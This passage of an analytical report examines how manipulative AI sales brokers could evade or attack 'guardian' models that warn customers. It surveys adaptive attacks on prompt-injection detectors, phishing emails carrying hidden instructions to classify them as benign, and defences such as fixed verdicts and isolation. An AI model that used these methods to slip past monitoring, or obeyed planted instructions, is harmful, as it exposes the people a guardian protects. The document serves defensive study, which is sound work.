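Each warning that the customer ignores gives the broker another try. With *p* = 5%, the broker succeeds 5% of the time if every alarm ends the conversation, 9.5% if half do and 34% if one in ten does. The last figure is right only if the conversation can go on indefinitely and earlier warnings don't make the customer more suspicious, so it is probably too high.

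An attacker can also try messages on a test account, a middle option between a copy of the guardian and a real customer. Lowd and Meek describe a spammer who opens an account behind the filter and sends messages to it. A broker's operator could likewise pose as a customer and read the guardian's private notes directly.

A seller with many customers can also test pitches on some of them. If a million customers use the same guardian, losing 60 of them to find a pitch that works on the rest may be worthwhile. Lowd and Meek make a similar calculation for spam. They consider 100,000 test messages reasonable for getting 10 million emails through, but 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. An employer trying to manipulate a single employee has no other targets to test messages on.

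A message that passes a copy of the guardian may still fail against the real one. The copy may be an older version, or it may lack the earlier conversation that the real guardian has as context. Language models can also give different verdicts on the same message from one run to the next. In the extreme case, the copy and the real guardian each pass 5% of messages at random. Sixty tries on the copy would very likely produce a pass, but the message that passed would still have only a 5% chance against the real guardian.

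The broker can guard against such flukes by running each promising message several times. Lowd and Meek expected that spammers facing a filter with random errors could similarly send more test messages and average the results. Randomness therefore adds runs to a search on a copy but does not prevent it. It is a more useful defence in live contact, where the broker cannot send the same customer the same message ten times without seeming odd.

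### How a customer gives the verdict away

Without a copy of the guardian, the broker has to guess its verdict from what the customer does next, because the guardian's notes are private. The customer may go silent for a minute while reading a note, ask about something the broker had avoided, such as the fee, or turn curt after being chatty. They may also paste in a question that doesn't sound like them, because the guardian can suggest how to respond. The broker also always learns whether the customer bought the fund.

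Each of these reactions has other possible explanations, since a customer may go silent to answer the door or ask about the fee because it matters to them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that customers ask about the fee after 60% of flagged messages and 20% of unflagged ones. A broker that initially put the chance of a warning at 50% would raise it to 75% after hearing the question. If it sent the same message to three customers and all of them asked, it could be 96% sure, provided their reactions were independent. The broker can therefore learn a great deal about the guardian from a large group of customers, though little from any one of them, even if nobody mentions a warning.

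If a customer becomes suspicious after a certain line, the broker has reason to drop it, whether or not a warning from the guardian caused the suspicion. This makes leaks through the customer's behaviour hard to prevent. A designer can hide the guardian's verdict and limit how often anyone can query it, but cannot ask customers to hide their doubts from the broker.

### Getting past the guardian and still persuading the customer

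A message that passes is useless to the broker unless it also sells the fund. The easiest way to get past the guardian is to write an honest message, so a search that rewards only passing may well produce one. The broker therefore has to test each version for persuasiveness too, but it has no test for that as convenient as a copy of the guardian. Bay and Yearick describe a similar gap in problem solving. A model that makes more attempts is more likely to produce at least one correct answer, but it still cannot identify that answer without a reliable checker.

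Testing persuasion on people is slow because each test takes a conversation, and the results are noisy because people differ. In the experiment with 120 participants, the persuader's success was 20 points higher in the board pitch and 19 points lower in hiring when it had a profile of the participant, but neither difference was statistically significant.

A broker comparing two versions of a pitch faces the same problem. By a standard calculation, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference, it would need about 90 people per version if the success rates were 30% and 50%, and nearly 1,400 per version if they were 30% and 35%. Testing a version on a copy of the guardian, by contrast, can take seconds.

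The broker could instead test on customers simulated by a language model, but these are doubtful substitutes for real ones. Wachowiak and colleagues cite research showing that models' judgments of how persuasive a message is differ significantly from people's. A search over thousands of versions could select the one that best exploits the simulated customer's quirks.

Two things make the problem easier for a persuader. A large seller may already have records of many thousands of conversations and their outcomes, which would be enough to compare pitches whose success rates differ by only a few percentage points. The broker can also start from a pitch that it knows sells and look for a small change that gets it past the guardian, instead of searching for the most persuasive message that passes.

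Lowd and Meek's spammer does this, but uses a cost function instead of the test on people. The function measures how much each change weakens the pitch. Having such a function is a fairly mild assumption for spam, where adding a few dozen innocuous words leaves the pitch intact. It is a much stronger assumption for a broker, because the sentence the guardian flags may be the one that sells the fund. If the pitch depends mostly on an invented deadline and the guardian catches every version of it, the minimal cost is high, and more tries won't lower it.

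For a guardian, the minimal adversarial cost would be the persuasive power a manipulator has to give up to pass. Experiments on guardians have not measured this. Measuring it would require searching for versions of the pitches that pass, then testing both those and the originals on enough people to detect a modest loss in persuasive power.

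## What adaptive attacks did to published defences, and how far the result carries over

Security researchers have attacked other AI defences, often knowing exactly how they worked, and most of those defences failed. This is the closest evidence on how guardians would fare against a persuader that searches for messages they will let through. Whether guardians would fail too depends on how closely they resemble those defences and how closely the persuader resembles the attackers.

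### Twelve published defences

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 defences. Some protect against *jailbreaks*, in which a user tries to make a model produce content its developer prohibits. The rest protect AI agents against prompt injections. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

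Three of the defences add instructions or markers to the model's prompt, three retrain the model on known attacks, four add a separate detector, and two rely on information the attacker isn't supposed to know. Adaptive attacks defeated all four approaches. Spotlighting uses markers to help the model tell trusted from untrusted text. A benchmark's ready-made attacks succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. For MetaSecAlign, a retrained model, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%.

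All the attacks worked by trying messages, scoring them and revising the best ones. They came in four families:

- *Gradient* attacks use the model's internals to calculate which words to change.
- *Reinforcement learning* attacks train a language model on its own successes and failures.
- *Search* attacks ask a language model to improve on earlier attempts.
- *Human* attackers write and revise the messages themselves.

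The researchers chose attacks they expected to work against each defence, and the benchmarks differed, so the figures can't be used to rank the defences. They assumed an attacker with ample computing power because they wanted to know whether an attacker could break each defence at all, not how much of it they would need.

A defence called MELON runs the agent a second time with a neutral request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same action anyway, the action probably came from the text it read, and MELON raises an alarm. With one model as the agent, the search attack succeeded in 76% of scenarios without any information about MELON and in 95% with full knowledge of its design, so most of its success required only feedback from trial and error. This suggests that a persuader would gain more from testing messages on a copy of the guardian than from reading the guardian's documentation.

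### Four detectors and a contest

The four detectors are the defences most like a guardian, because each reads text from outside and flags apparent attacks. Nasr and colleagues tested them on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles tasks such as email and travel bookings while some of the text it reads contains an attacker's instruction. The search attack could make up to 800 queries per scenario. After each query, it received the detector's verdict and confidence score and the agent's response, and another model graded the attempt from 1 to 10.

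These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent. An attack counted as a success only if it got past the detector and the agent also did what the attacker wanted.

| Detector | Success of a fixed attack | Success of adaptive search | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
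| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |

Only PIGuard appeared perfect against the fixed attack and then mostly failed against adaptive ones. PromptGuard and Model Armor barely reduced the fixed attack's success, so they were weak before anyone adapted to them. With GPT-5 Mini as the agent, the fixed attack never worked even without a detector, so a fixed-attack test on that model would have given even a useless detector a perfect score. Adaptive search succeeded against GPT-5 Mini in 75% of scenarios without a detector and in 49% to 81% with one.

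The last column of the table shows that the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with Protect AI or PIGuard in place, compared with 74% without a detector. Many of the successful attack messages did not look harmful, and Nasr and colleagues argue that a detector could not flag them without also flagging far more harmless text. They also doubt that the more resistant detectors would stay resistant at a false alarm rate that users would accept.

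The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could see the agent's reasoning and actions after each submission, but the researchers did not tell them that a defence might be running. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded in each scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

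The 100% means that at least one person in the crowd succeeded in each scenario. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the automated search. Most individual submissions failed. With PromptGuard, 1% to 24% of them worked, depending on the model. The crowd's combined result is a reasonable guide to scammers who share what works, but one contestant's result is a better guide to a single broker.

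### Why fixed tests flatter a defence

In real use, the defender publishes a defence and the attacker then responds to it. A test with fixed attacks reverses that order, because the developer can study the attacks before finishing the defence. Many developers train their defences on those attacks.

The same thing had already happened with image classifiers. Small changes to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it, and researchers published many defences against this. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods of detecting the altered pictures. A year later, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner got round defences that had seemed strong mainly because they disrupted the calculations behind the standard attacks. Nasr and colleagues recount that variants of simple,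 known attacks kept breaking image defences published at leading conferences. The exception was training the model against an attacker that kept adapting to it as it learned.

Adaptation does not always raise attack success as much as it did for the 12 defences. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that, across several defences on a small model, the average success rate was 21.7% for the best fixed attack and 41.8% for the best adaptive one. On another small model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

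Some developers now state the limits of their tests. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which presents a defence against jailbreaks, distinguishes attackers who don't know a defence exists, those who know it exists, and those who know its exact rule. Its experiments cover only the first group, and it claims no robustness against attackers who know the rule.

An adaptive test can also mislead if the attack never has a first success to build on. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a training method against prompt injection, tried an attack that learns from its successes. In most set-ups it had none, so its score stayed at zero. The paper does not count this as evidence for its defence, because the attack may only have been too weak to start. A high survival rate is more convincing when the same attack has broken other targets.

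### Web agents

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) extends the evidence to AI agents that use websites on a person's behalf. Its test pages contain pop-ups that try to get the agent to download a file, enter login details or grant a permission. The pop-ups are worded like ordinary notices, and their harmful destination is not visible on the screen.

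The attacker was a language model that had a description of each defence and could revise a page for up to ten rounds. It had access to the defence's feedback but not its weights. Its attack success rate averaged about 92%, both against agents that see only screenshots and against agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and fields.

On its own, this average exaggerates the effect of adaptation. Without any defence, the fixed versions of the pages already succeeded 92% of the time against screenshot agents and 89% of the time against the others, and most defences lowered these figures by only a few points or not at all. Adaptation could make a large difference only where a defence had been working:

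| Defence | Agent | Fixed pages | Adapted pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard | Screenshots only | 24% | 78% |
| SnapGuard | Screenshots and page elements | 16% | 81% |
| DeAction | Screenshots only | 61% | 88% |
| DeAction | Screenshots and page elements | 70% | 74% |
| In-Context Defense | Screenshots only | 37% | 70% |

Nearly all of SnapGuard's alarms came from a check on the page's visual complexity. This has little to do with a pop-up's purpose, which probably made the check easy to evade. DeAction is more like a guardian, since it uses a general model to judge whether each action fits the user's task. It lost only four points with the better-informed agents, but with them it also raised false alarms in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages.

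The results for a detector called WARD show that training against an adaptive attacker can make a detector robust to the kinds of attack used in training but not to other kinds. *WARD* (2026) reports that the detector became more robust with each round of this training. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, it blocked every attack from an older benchmark whose pop-ups stated the harmful task openly. But the fixed pages with ordinary wording still succeeded 87% to 92% of the time, before anyone had adapted them to WARD.

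Zhang and colleagues then retrained one version of WARD on their own pages. The fixed attacks stopped working entirely, but false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1% to 39% with screenshot agents and to 77% with the others. The result does not show how well the retrained detector would hold up against a new round of adaptation.

The researchers also tried the adapted pages on two other agents, without changing the pages or querying those agents first. On average, 84% to 95% of these attempts succeeded, depending on the agent and on what it could see. The attacker still had an advantage, because it had already tuned each page against the same defence, and the test reused only pages that had worked in at least two of three runs on the original agent. This is like a broker who has already practised against the same guardian while it was protecting another customer.

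### Defences that have held up better

Two recent models have resisted adaptive attacks much better than the defences of 2025. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained an attacker model to find prompt injections and used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. This method resembles the one kind of training that had worked for image classifiers. In scenarios held out from training, the attacker succeeded against GPT-5.6 in fewer than 4% of attempts. The same attacker had found working attacks against all the earlier GPT-5 models, so the low rate is some evidence that GPT-5.6 is more robust.

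However, OpenAI ran this test itself, using the same attacker that had helped train the model. On other attacks and scenarios that OpenAI had held out, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the time. The 4% is also an average over attempts, so a persistent attacker could eventually break a higher share of scenarios. Wallace and colleagues call robustness "far from solved".

Google DeepMind tested its own Gemini 4 Argon more severely. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) used 16 cooperating AI agents to search for injections in 100 scenarios. Gemini 4 Argon resisted the first 150 queries in 87 scenarios and all 320 in 66. Three open-weight models resisted in only one scenario each. The attack goals were harmless actions unrelated to the user's task, so the model could not resist by recognising a harmful request, and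 the researchers had switched off Google's additional defences.

A filter written in ordinary code did better still. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports on nine defence set-ups for models that held secrets. An adaptive attacker eventually broke every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself. The filter checked each reply before it reached the user and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

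Such a filter can look for the exact secret, but nobody can give a guardian an exact list of manipulative sentences. Nasr and colleagues left out another strong type of defence, in which the agent fixes its plan before reading any outside text, because most of their attacks could not have succeeded against it. A customer can't use that protection either, because customers talk to a broker so that what the broker says can affect their decision.

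### From prompt injection to persuasion

The argument by analogy is that guardians will fail because they resemble the defences that adaptive attacks broke, and persuaders resemble the attackers. The comparison between guardians and those defences is a good one. A guardian and an injection detector both use a learned model to classify open-ended text, where the same thing can be said in countless ways, and both have to let honest text through.

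Detectors either missed disguised commands or disrupted ordinary work, and this trade-off is probably worse for a guardian. A command to an AI agent doesn't belong in a calendar entry, but a broker's honest and manipulative pitches may recommend the same fund with mostly the same facts.

Three of the four detectors were small classifiers, whereas the guardians in the persuasion experiments were general language models that could read the whole conversation. The results for GPT-5.6 and Gemini 4 Argon show that capable models can resist adaptive attacks far better than the older defences did. But those models were refusing to follow instructions, which is a different task from recognising manipulation aimed at someone else.

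The comparison is weaker on the attacker's side, and the first difference is in how the attacker measures success. A program can check whether an AI agent sent the attacker's email, but Nasr and colleagues found that a yes or no gave too little information to guide a search, so they added a score from 1 to 10. A persuader with a copy of the guardian gets better feedback on getting past it, because the guardian's notes explain what it objected to. The persuader could use the same explanations that made warnings more effective for simulated users to work out what to change.

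A persuader gets poor feedback on whether its messages persuade, since tests on people are slow and simulated customers may reward the wrong thing. Even the security researchers had trouble with misleading scores. In one experiment, the attacking model learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase, without really succeeding, and the researchers had to check the successful attacks by hand. The equivalent check for a persuader is a test on people.

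The attacks didn't need many attempts. When the search beat a detector with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, it took a median of 21 to 46 queries, depending on the detector. Zhang and colleagues' attacker needed at most ten rounds. Anyone with a copy of the guardian can make that many attempts, but a broker that has to practise on the customer it wants to persuade usually can't.

A persuader with only one attempt therefore depends on what it can practise on beforehand. Zhang and colleagues' pages kept working when the agent changed and the defence stayed the same. But *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) found that injections tuned on small open models did not work on GPT-5. Practising on a different guardian from the one it will face may likewise help a persuader little.

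An attacker also can't rehearse a conversation as fully as a web page. In the injection experiments, the attacker usually placed one piece of text in one position and could retry it under the same conditions. A broker has to respond to whatever the customer says, and the guardian checks every reply. If each reply passed 90% of the time, independently of the others, a ten-message pitch would get through without a warning only 35% of the time.

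The largest difference between prompt injection and manipulation is the target. A disguised command works fully if the agent carries it out, so the disguise doesn't weaken the attack. A sales pitch may lose much of its force when the broker tones it down, and if the broker tones it down far enough, it becomes honest. Prompt injection experiments have no equivalent outcome, because an agent that follows an attacker's command has always failed.

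### What a guardian's developer should expect

The attacks on published defences are a good reason to distrust detection rates measured on fixed messages. They also make it likely that a persuader with a copy of an ordinary guardian could find versions of many of its pitches that the guardian would pass. They are much weaker evidence about a persuader that has no copy and gets only one attempt. Detectors still have some use, and even Nasr and colleagues recommend them as a limited part of a broader defence, where they can stop some unsophisticated attacks.

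They cannot predict how many people the persuader would win over. Suppose it finds a passing version for a share *q* of its pitches, and these succeed with a share *v* of people. For the rest, it uses the original pitch and accepts the warnings. In the experiment with 120 participants, the original pitches succeeded 30.4% of the time with a guardian present, so the persuader's overall success would be

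*qv* + (1 − *q*) × 30.4%.

Assume *q* is 90%, similar to the attacks' success rates against most of the detectors. If the versions that pass are as persuasive as the originals were without a guardian (*v* = 65.4%), the persuader succeeds 62% of the time and the guardian is nearly useless. If *v* is only 35%, the persuader succeeds 34.5% of the time, and most of the protection remains. If *v* is below 30.4%, the persuader would do better to ignore the guardian. The attacks on published defences provide evidence about *q*, but only experiments with people can measure *v*.

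## Instructions and arguments aimed at the guardian itself

A broker whose pitch sets off warnings can keep every sentence meant for the customer and add text meant for the guardian, so that the same manipulation gets a milder verdict. This *attacks* the guardian by changing how it judges, whereas rewriting the pitch would *evade* it by giving it different text to judge.

One can tell the two apart by removing the added text and checking what the customer loses. In a message *m* + *a*, where *a* is the added text, *a* works only on the guardian if it neither informs nor influences the customer but makes *s*(*m* + *a*) lower than *s*(*m*). A successful attack avoids the main drawback of evasion for the broker, which is that a toned-down pitch may sell fewer funds. The attack leaves the pitch at full strength, so the persuader's success could return to what it was without a guardian.

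### One stream of text

A language model receives its input as a single sequence of words and word fragments. For a guardian, that sequence contains its developer's instructions, the conversation so far and the broker's latest message. Special markers can show where each part begins, but the model computes its output from the whole sequence, and only its training leads it to treat one sentence as an order and another as material to examine. An ordinary language model lacks the separation available in database software, which can take a command and its data through separate channels so that the data never runs as a command.

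A guardian has to understand the broker's text to judge it, and a prompt injection exploits this. The guardian's developer wants the text to affect the verdict only through what it reveals about manipulation. Training can encourage this but can't guarantee it.

A guardian that follows a whole conversation is more exposed to instructions aimed at it than one that judges each message alone, because an instruction in the broker's second message is still in the input when the guardian judges the twentieth. Judging each message alone would limit the instruction's effect to one verdict, but the guardian would then miss pressure that builds up over several messages.

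### When explaining an offer becomes an attack

The broker might add a paragraph explaining that the fund's fee is high because its managers research small companies, and that a comparison with cheaper funds would be misleading. The paragraph contains no instructions. Honest brokers also write such explanations, which can help a guardian avoid false alarms like those over expected returns in the investment scenario.

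Google drew a similar line when it studied web pages with text for AI readers, counting a page as benign if the text only asked an AI summariser to add relevant context. @IT's *Googleが20億のWebを分析 AIを狙う「間接的プロンプトインジェクション」の実態* (2026) reports Google's warning that such text easily becomes malicious if it adds misinformation or sends users to another site. By this standard, text may address a machine as long as it doesn't mislead the person who relies on that machine.

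The distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation also applies to the guardian. A broker that gives true and relevant reasons is providing honest context, even if it wrote them with the guardian in mind, but one that makes false claims or uses rhetoric to exploit the model's biases is attacking it. A paragraph is harder to classify when it is true and visible, but the broker chose it because tests on a copy of the guardian showed that it lowers the score of almost any pitch. A developer could look for this weakness by adding the same paragraph to honest and manipulative pitches. If it lowers both scores equally, the guardian is responding to the paragraph's reassuring tone rather than its relevance to the offer.

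*Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) found that adding persuasive language to maths solutions raised the scores language models gave them, even though it didn't make the solutions any more correct. The bias remained when the models compared two solutions side by side.

The error is easy to see in maths because tone has no bearing on whether a solution is correct. Manipulation has no answer key, so tone may affect a guardian's verdict even more. But developers instruct guardians to look for persuasive tactics, so rhetoric that raises a grader's score might make a guardian more likely to flag a message. The maths experiments can't show which effect is stronger.

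A guardian also usually sees only the broker's arguments. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) studies a model that judges between two competing advocates, and includes experiments that separate the legal content of their arguments from the rhetoric. A designer could similarly have a second model argue the customer's case before the guardian decides. This would help if the guardian had missed the objections, but less so if it favours whichever side writes more persuasively, as the side-by-side maths results suggest it might.

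### Cases from email and the web

AI email filters resemble a guardian because they also read hostile messages and classify them. Cyber Security News reported on a phishing email from August 2025 that posed as a Gmail notice about an expiring password and carried text meant to confuse AI-based defences. A fake Booking.com invoice followed on 6 September. According to SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners*, it contained concealed instructions to classify the email as benign and, as an argument for doing so, an innocent account of what the email was.

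In *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, Scholten and Filar (June 2026) reported that almost all the injections the email security company Sublime Security was seeing from real attackers tried to get an AI filter to judge a malicious message harmless. The company seldom saw attempts to push the model into forbidden behaviour.

Some of these emails contain unrelated, harmless text that the recipient can't see, instead of instructions to the filter. IT Brew reported that one contained a whole romance novel. The spammers in Lowd and Meek's experiments did much the same with innocuous words two decades ago. Sublime's Wescott told IT Brew that he had seen a few dozen such emails in one week, but said, "We did not see it work." That is encouraging, but a company can count the attacks its filter caught more easily than those it missed.

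These attacks are still rare, making up less than 1% of observed phishing according to Paubox. Microsoft (2026) searched email for concealed instructions to AI systems and instead found finance-themed phishing that used the same kind of concealment to get past filters. But in October 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Barracuda had found emails designed to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. A broker attacking a guardian would likewise aim a pitch at the person and different content at the guardian.

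*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, 2026) analysed 1.2 billion web addresses and found 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages, or about one page in 100,000. Some tried to manipulate reputations, and others targeted AI systems used in hiring. Google's scans found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. But neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint saw sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026).

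These counts don't measure how often the attacks succeed, because a filter that an injection has fooled raises no alarm. In its early scans, Google found many injections in research papers, teaching material and security articles that were merely discussing the subject. A guardian therefore can't treat every instruction-like sentence as an attack, or it would flag a customer's security newsletter.

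### How often injections work on current assistants

Developers now publish injection rates for assistants that browse or use a computer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports tests of several Claude models in 129 browser scenarios, with ten attempts at each and injections written by professional attackers. These are the results for models using extended thinking:

| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with a success | Scenarios with a success, safeguards on |
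|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 | 1 |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 | 0 |
| Opus 5 | 3.7% | 11 | 0 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.9% | 9 | 0 |

Without safeguards, Mythos 5 did far worse than Sonnet 5 despite being more capable, so resistance to injection doesn't simply rise with general ability, which is good news for small guardians. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that the inexpensive Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. It did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, but most of its weakness there involved operating a graphical interface, which a guardian doesn't need to do.

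An earlier version of the Gray Swan comparison used 1,130 attacks selected because they worked across several models. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic ran this comparison itself, and the attacks had not been tuned to Opus 5. Its later *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it includes.

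*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol had robustness scores of 99.99% against direct injections and 97.13% against indirect ones, which arrive in outside material. If the scores are the share of attacks resisted, one direct attack in 10,000 succeeded, compared with about one indirect attack in 35. A guardian faces indirect injections because the broker's messages are outside material.

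Models have quickly become harder to break. According to VentureBeat, in February 2026 an attacker with 200 attempts could break Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface 78.6% of the time without safeguards. By July, Anthropic's attacker broke Opus 5 in only one of 14 computer-use scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. But Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect prompt injection is not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on".

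These rates may also be too optimistic for a guardian. The attacks in such tests typically try to make an assistant do something harmful, such as send out private data or delete files, but an attacker may only need a guardian to stay silent. The zeros in the table come from two safeguards together, one that flags suspicious incoming text and one that blocks dangerous outgoing actions. Blocking actions could not help a guardian, because silence is the right response to most messages and wrongful silence looks the same as correct silence. In Anthropic's coding test, which used only the check on incoming text, the number of scenarios in which an attack on Opus 5 succeeded fell from 13 to 4 out of 40.

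### What a failed injection costs the broker

A person using an ordinary assistant often never sees the injection, but a customer chatting with a broker usually reads the same messages as the guardian. An obvious instruction to the guardian would therefore show the customer that the broker knows about the guardian and wants to silence it, which would damage the broker more than most warnings from the guardian could.

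The success rates from the experiment with 120 participants, 65.4% without a guardian and 30.4% with one, give a rough idea of how much this deters the broker. Let *a* be the chance that an injection silences the guardian without the customer noticing, and *f* the broker's chance of a sale if the injection fails. Attacking is better for the broker than ordinary manipulation when

*a* × 65.4% + (1 − *a*) × *f* > 30.4%.

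If a failed injection exposes the broker and cuts its chance of a sale to 5%, the injection has to work more than 42% of the time to be worthwhile. If a failed injection goes unnoticed, the broker's chance of a sale stays at 30.4%, and any chance of success is worth taking. The guardian should therefore report attempted injections as well as resist them. An ordinary assistant can ignore a planted instruction and carry on with its task, but if a guardian does only that, the broker can try again without penalty.

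A reported injection should also count as strong evidence of manipulation only if honest conversations rarely contain similar text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of conversations are manipulative and 5% of those contain text that looks like an instruction to an AI. An alarm triggered by such text would be correct 83% of the time if one honest conversation in 10,000 contains it, but only 34% of the time if one in 1,000 does.

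The deterrent also disappears when the guardian reads something the user doesn't. This can easily happen because emails, web pages and attachments can contain text that never appears on the screen. About 70% of Khodayari's injections were in parts of the page that browsers don't display. The obvious remedy is for the guardian to judge only what the user sees, while a separate check compares the displayed message with the full file. A difference is suspicious but not proof, since undisplayed text has honest uses, such as describing images to blind users.

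A customer might skip page 30 of a fund's terms, while the guardian reads every word. The broker can put an argument aimed at the guardian there without hiding it, and if the customer does come across it, it will look like ordinary legal prose.

### A guardian that can only warn

An assistant that books travel or answers email needs powers that an attacker can turn against its user, but a guardian needs almost none of them. Its developer can leave out the tools for sending messages, opening links and spending money. Forcepoint similarly rates a browser assistant that can only summarise as low-risk, and one that can send emails or make payments as a high-value target.

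Removing the guardian's tools limits what an attacker can make it do, but the attacker's main goal is to stop it from warning the customer, which requires no tools. Restricting the form of the verdict matters more. If the guardian writes freely, a successful injection could make it recommend the fund to a customer who trusts it. If it can only choose among "no concern", "some concern" and "serious concern", the worst an attacker can get is a false "no concern".

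A fixed verdict has a drawback, though, since explanations protected simulated users better than a bare notice did. As a compromise, the guardian could return a verdict, the number of a tactic from a fixed list and the number of the suspicious sentence. Ordinary software could then show the customer that sentence with a prepared explanation. These explanations would be less specific than free text, but the broker could not use the guardian to write to the customer.

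The guardian should also have to say so explicitly when it has no concern. If silence means "no concern", as it did for Wachowiak and colleagues' warden, an injection can produce an all-clear just by derailing the model. If the software instead warns whenever the verdict is missing or malformed, the attacker has to get the model to output a valid "no concern" verdict.

Such a rule adds false alarms. If the model garbles one verdict in 500, a customer who receives 50 messages a day will get a needless warning every ten days on average. Running the guardian a second time before warning would cut the rate to one message in 250,000 if the errors are independent. A persuader could also deliberately set off alarms with harmless messages until the customer stops paying attention or switches the guardian off.

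### Separating, ranking and isolating

Several defences try to stop outside text from acting as an instruction. The simplest marks the text as data and tells the model not to follow any instructions inside the markers. This helps only to the extent that the model complies, and adaptive attacks have defeated a well-known defence of this kind. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes model-level checks that help Gemini treat emails and websites as information to read, along with separate classifiers that scan the material first. But an argument meant to persuade the guardian is also information to read, so even perfect separation of instructions from data would not stop it.

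Developers also train models to follow an *instruction hierarchy*, in which the developer's instructions outrank the user's and text from third parties has no authority. This suits a guardian well, because it never has a reason to obey the broker. A broker can get around the hierarchy by persuading the customer that the guardian is malfunctioning and should be told to ignore the rest of the conversation. The instruction then comes from someone the guardian is supposed to obey. A developer could have the guardian refuse such requests in the middle of a suspicious conversation, but people reasonably expect to be able to turn off their own software.

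Isolation limits the damage an attacker can do if hostile text takes control of the model reading it. Google runs Gemini's browsing and code in isolated virtual machines and uses fixed rules outside the model to restrict which links it can open, because "no detector catches every injection attempt". This can protect an agent well, since code can block a forbidden action whatever the model has read. It protects a guardian less, because the guardian's output is a judgement of the hostile text, and some model has to read the text to produce it.

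A designer could split that work between two models. One would read the broker's message and fill in a form with the fee, the claimed return, any deadline and the recommended fund. The other would judge the form without seeing the message. The form would have no field for commands or reassuring prose, so they could reach the second model only by corrupting the first. But it would also have no obvious field for flattery, guilt and mounting pressure, which are much of what a guardian looks for. Running a second guardian on the full text would recover these signals, and the software could warn if either guardian objected, though this would cause more false alarms.

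None of these defences helps with a false fact. If the broker says the fund charges 0.5% a year when it charges 2%, a guardian that ignores every planted instruction may still accept the figure and advise the customer accordingly. To catch the lie, it needs the fund's documents. It could search the web for them, but then it needs a tool again and has to read pages that the broker, or anyone else, may have written to influence it. It would be safer to give the guardian a fixed set of trusted records, such as a regulator's register of funds and fees. It could then check the broker's claims about the fee, but not those about the customer's own needs.

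## Manipulation that looks like honest advice

A register of fees can expose a broker that lies about the fee, but it doesn't help against one that tells no lies, plants no instructions and never sounds pushy. Such a broker has little need to rewrite its messages or attack the guardian, because each message could have come from an honest adviser.

### True statements chosen for their effect

Suppose a fund lost 20% over three years and then gained 21% over the last two, and a broker tells a customer only about the gain. The 21% figure is correct, but someone who bought the fund five years ago has lost about 3%. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of manipulation includes misrepresenting information, which a broker can do as badly with a true statement as with a false one.

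A guardian can't object to every omission, because any readable message leaves out almost everything. An omission matters if the missing fact would have changed the customer's mind, and the guardian can judge that only if it knows the fact. A guardian that sees only the text can at most notice something odd, such as a return quoted for only two years. But an honest broker might also quote two years, because the fund's own leaflet does.

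A series of messages reveals more than a single one. Suppose half of the relevant facts about the fund favour it and half count against it. An honest broker mentions facts at random, while a selective one mentions only those in the fund's favour. Either might send one favourable fact, but the honest broker would send ten in a row only once in 1,024 conversations. This test works only if the guardian knows that the facts are evenly split, because an honest broker would also send ten favourable facts about an excellent fund.

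### Harm spread over a friendly conversation

In a *romance-baiting* scam, the scammer spends weeks building a friendship or romance by text before steering the victim towards a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from the organisations that run these scams. In one operation with about 300 staff, 87% worked on making contact and building trust. Senior staff took over only when it was time to get the money.

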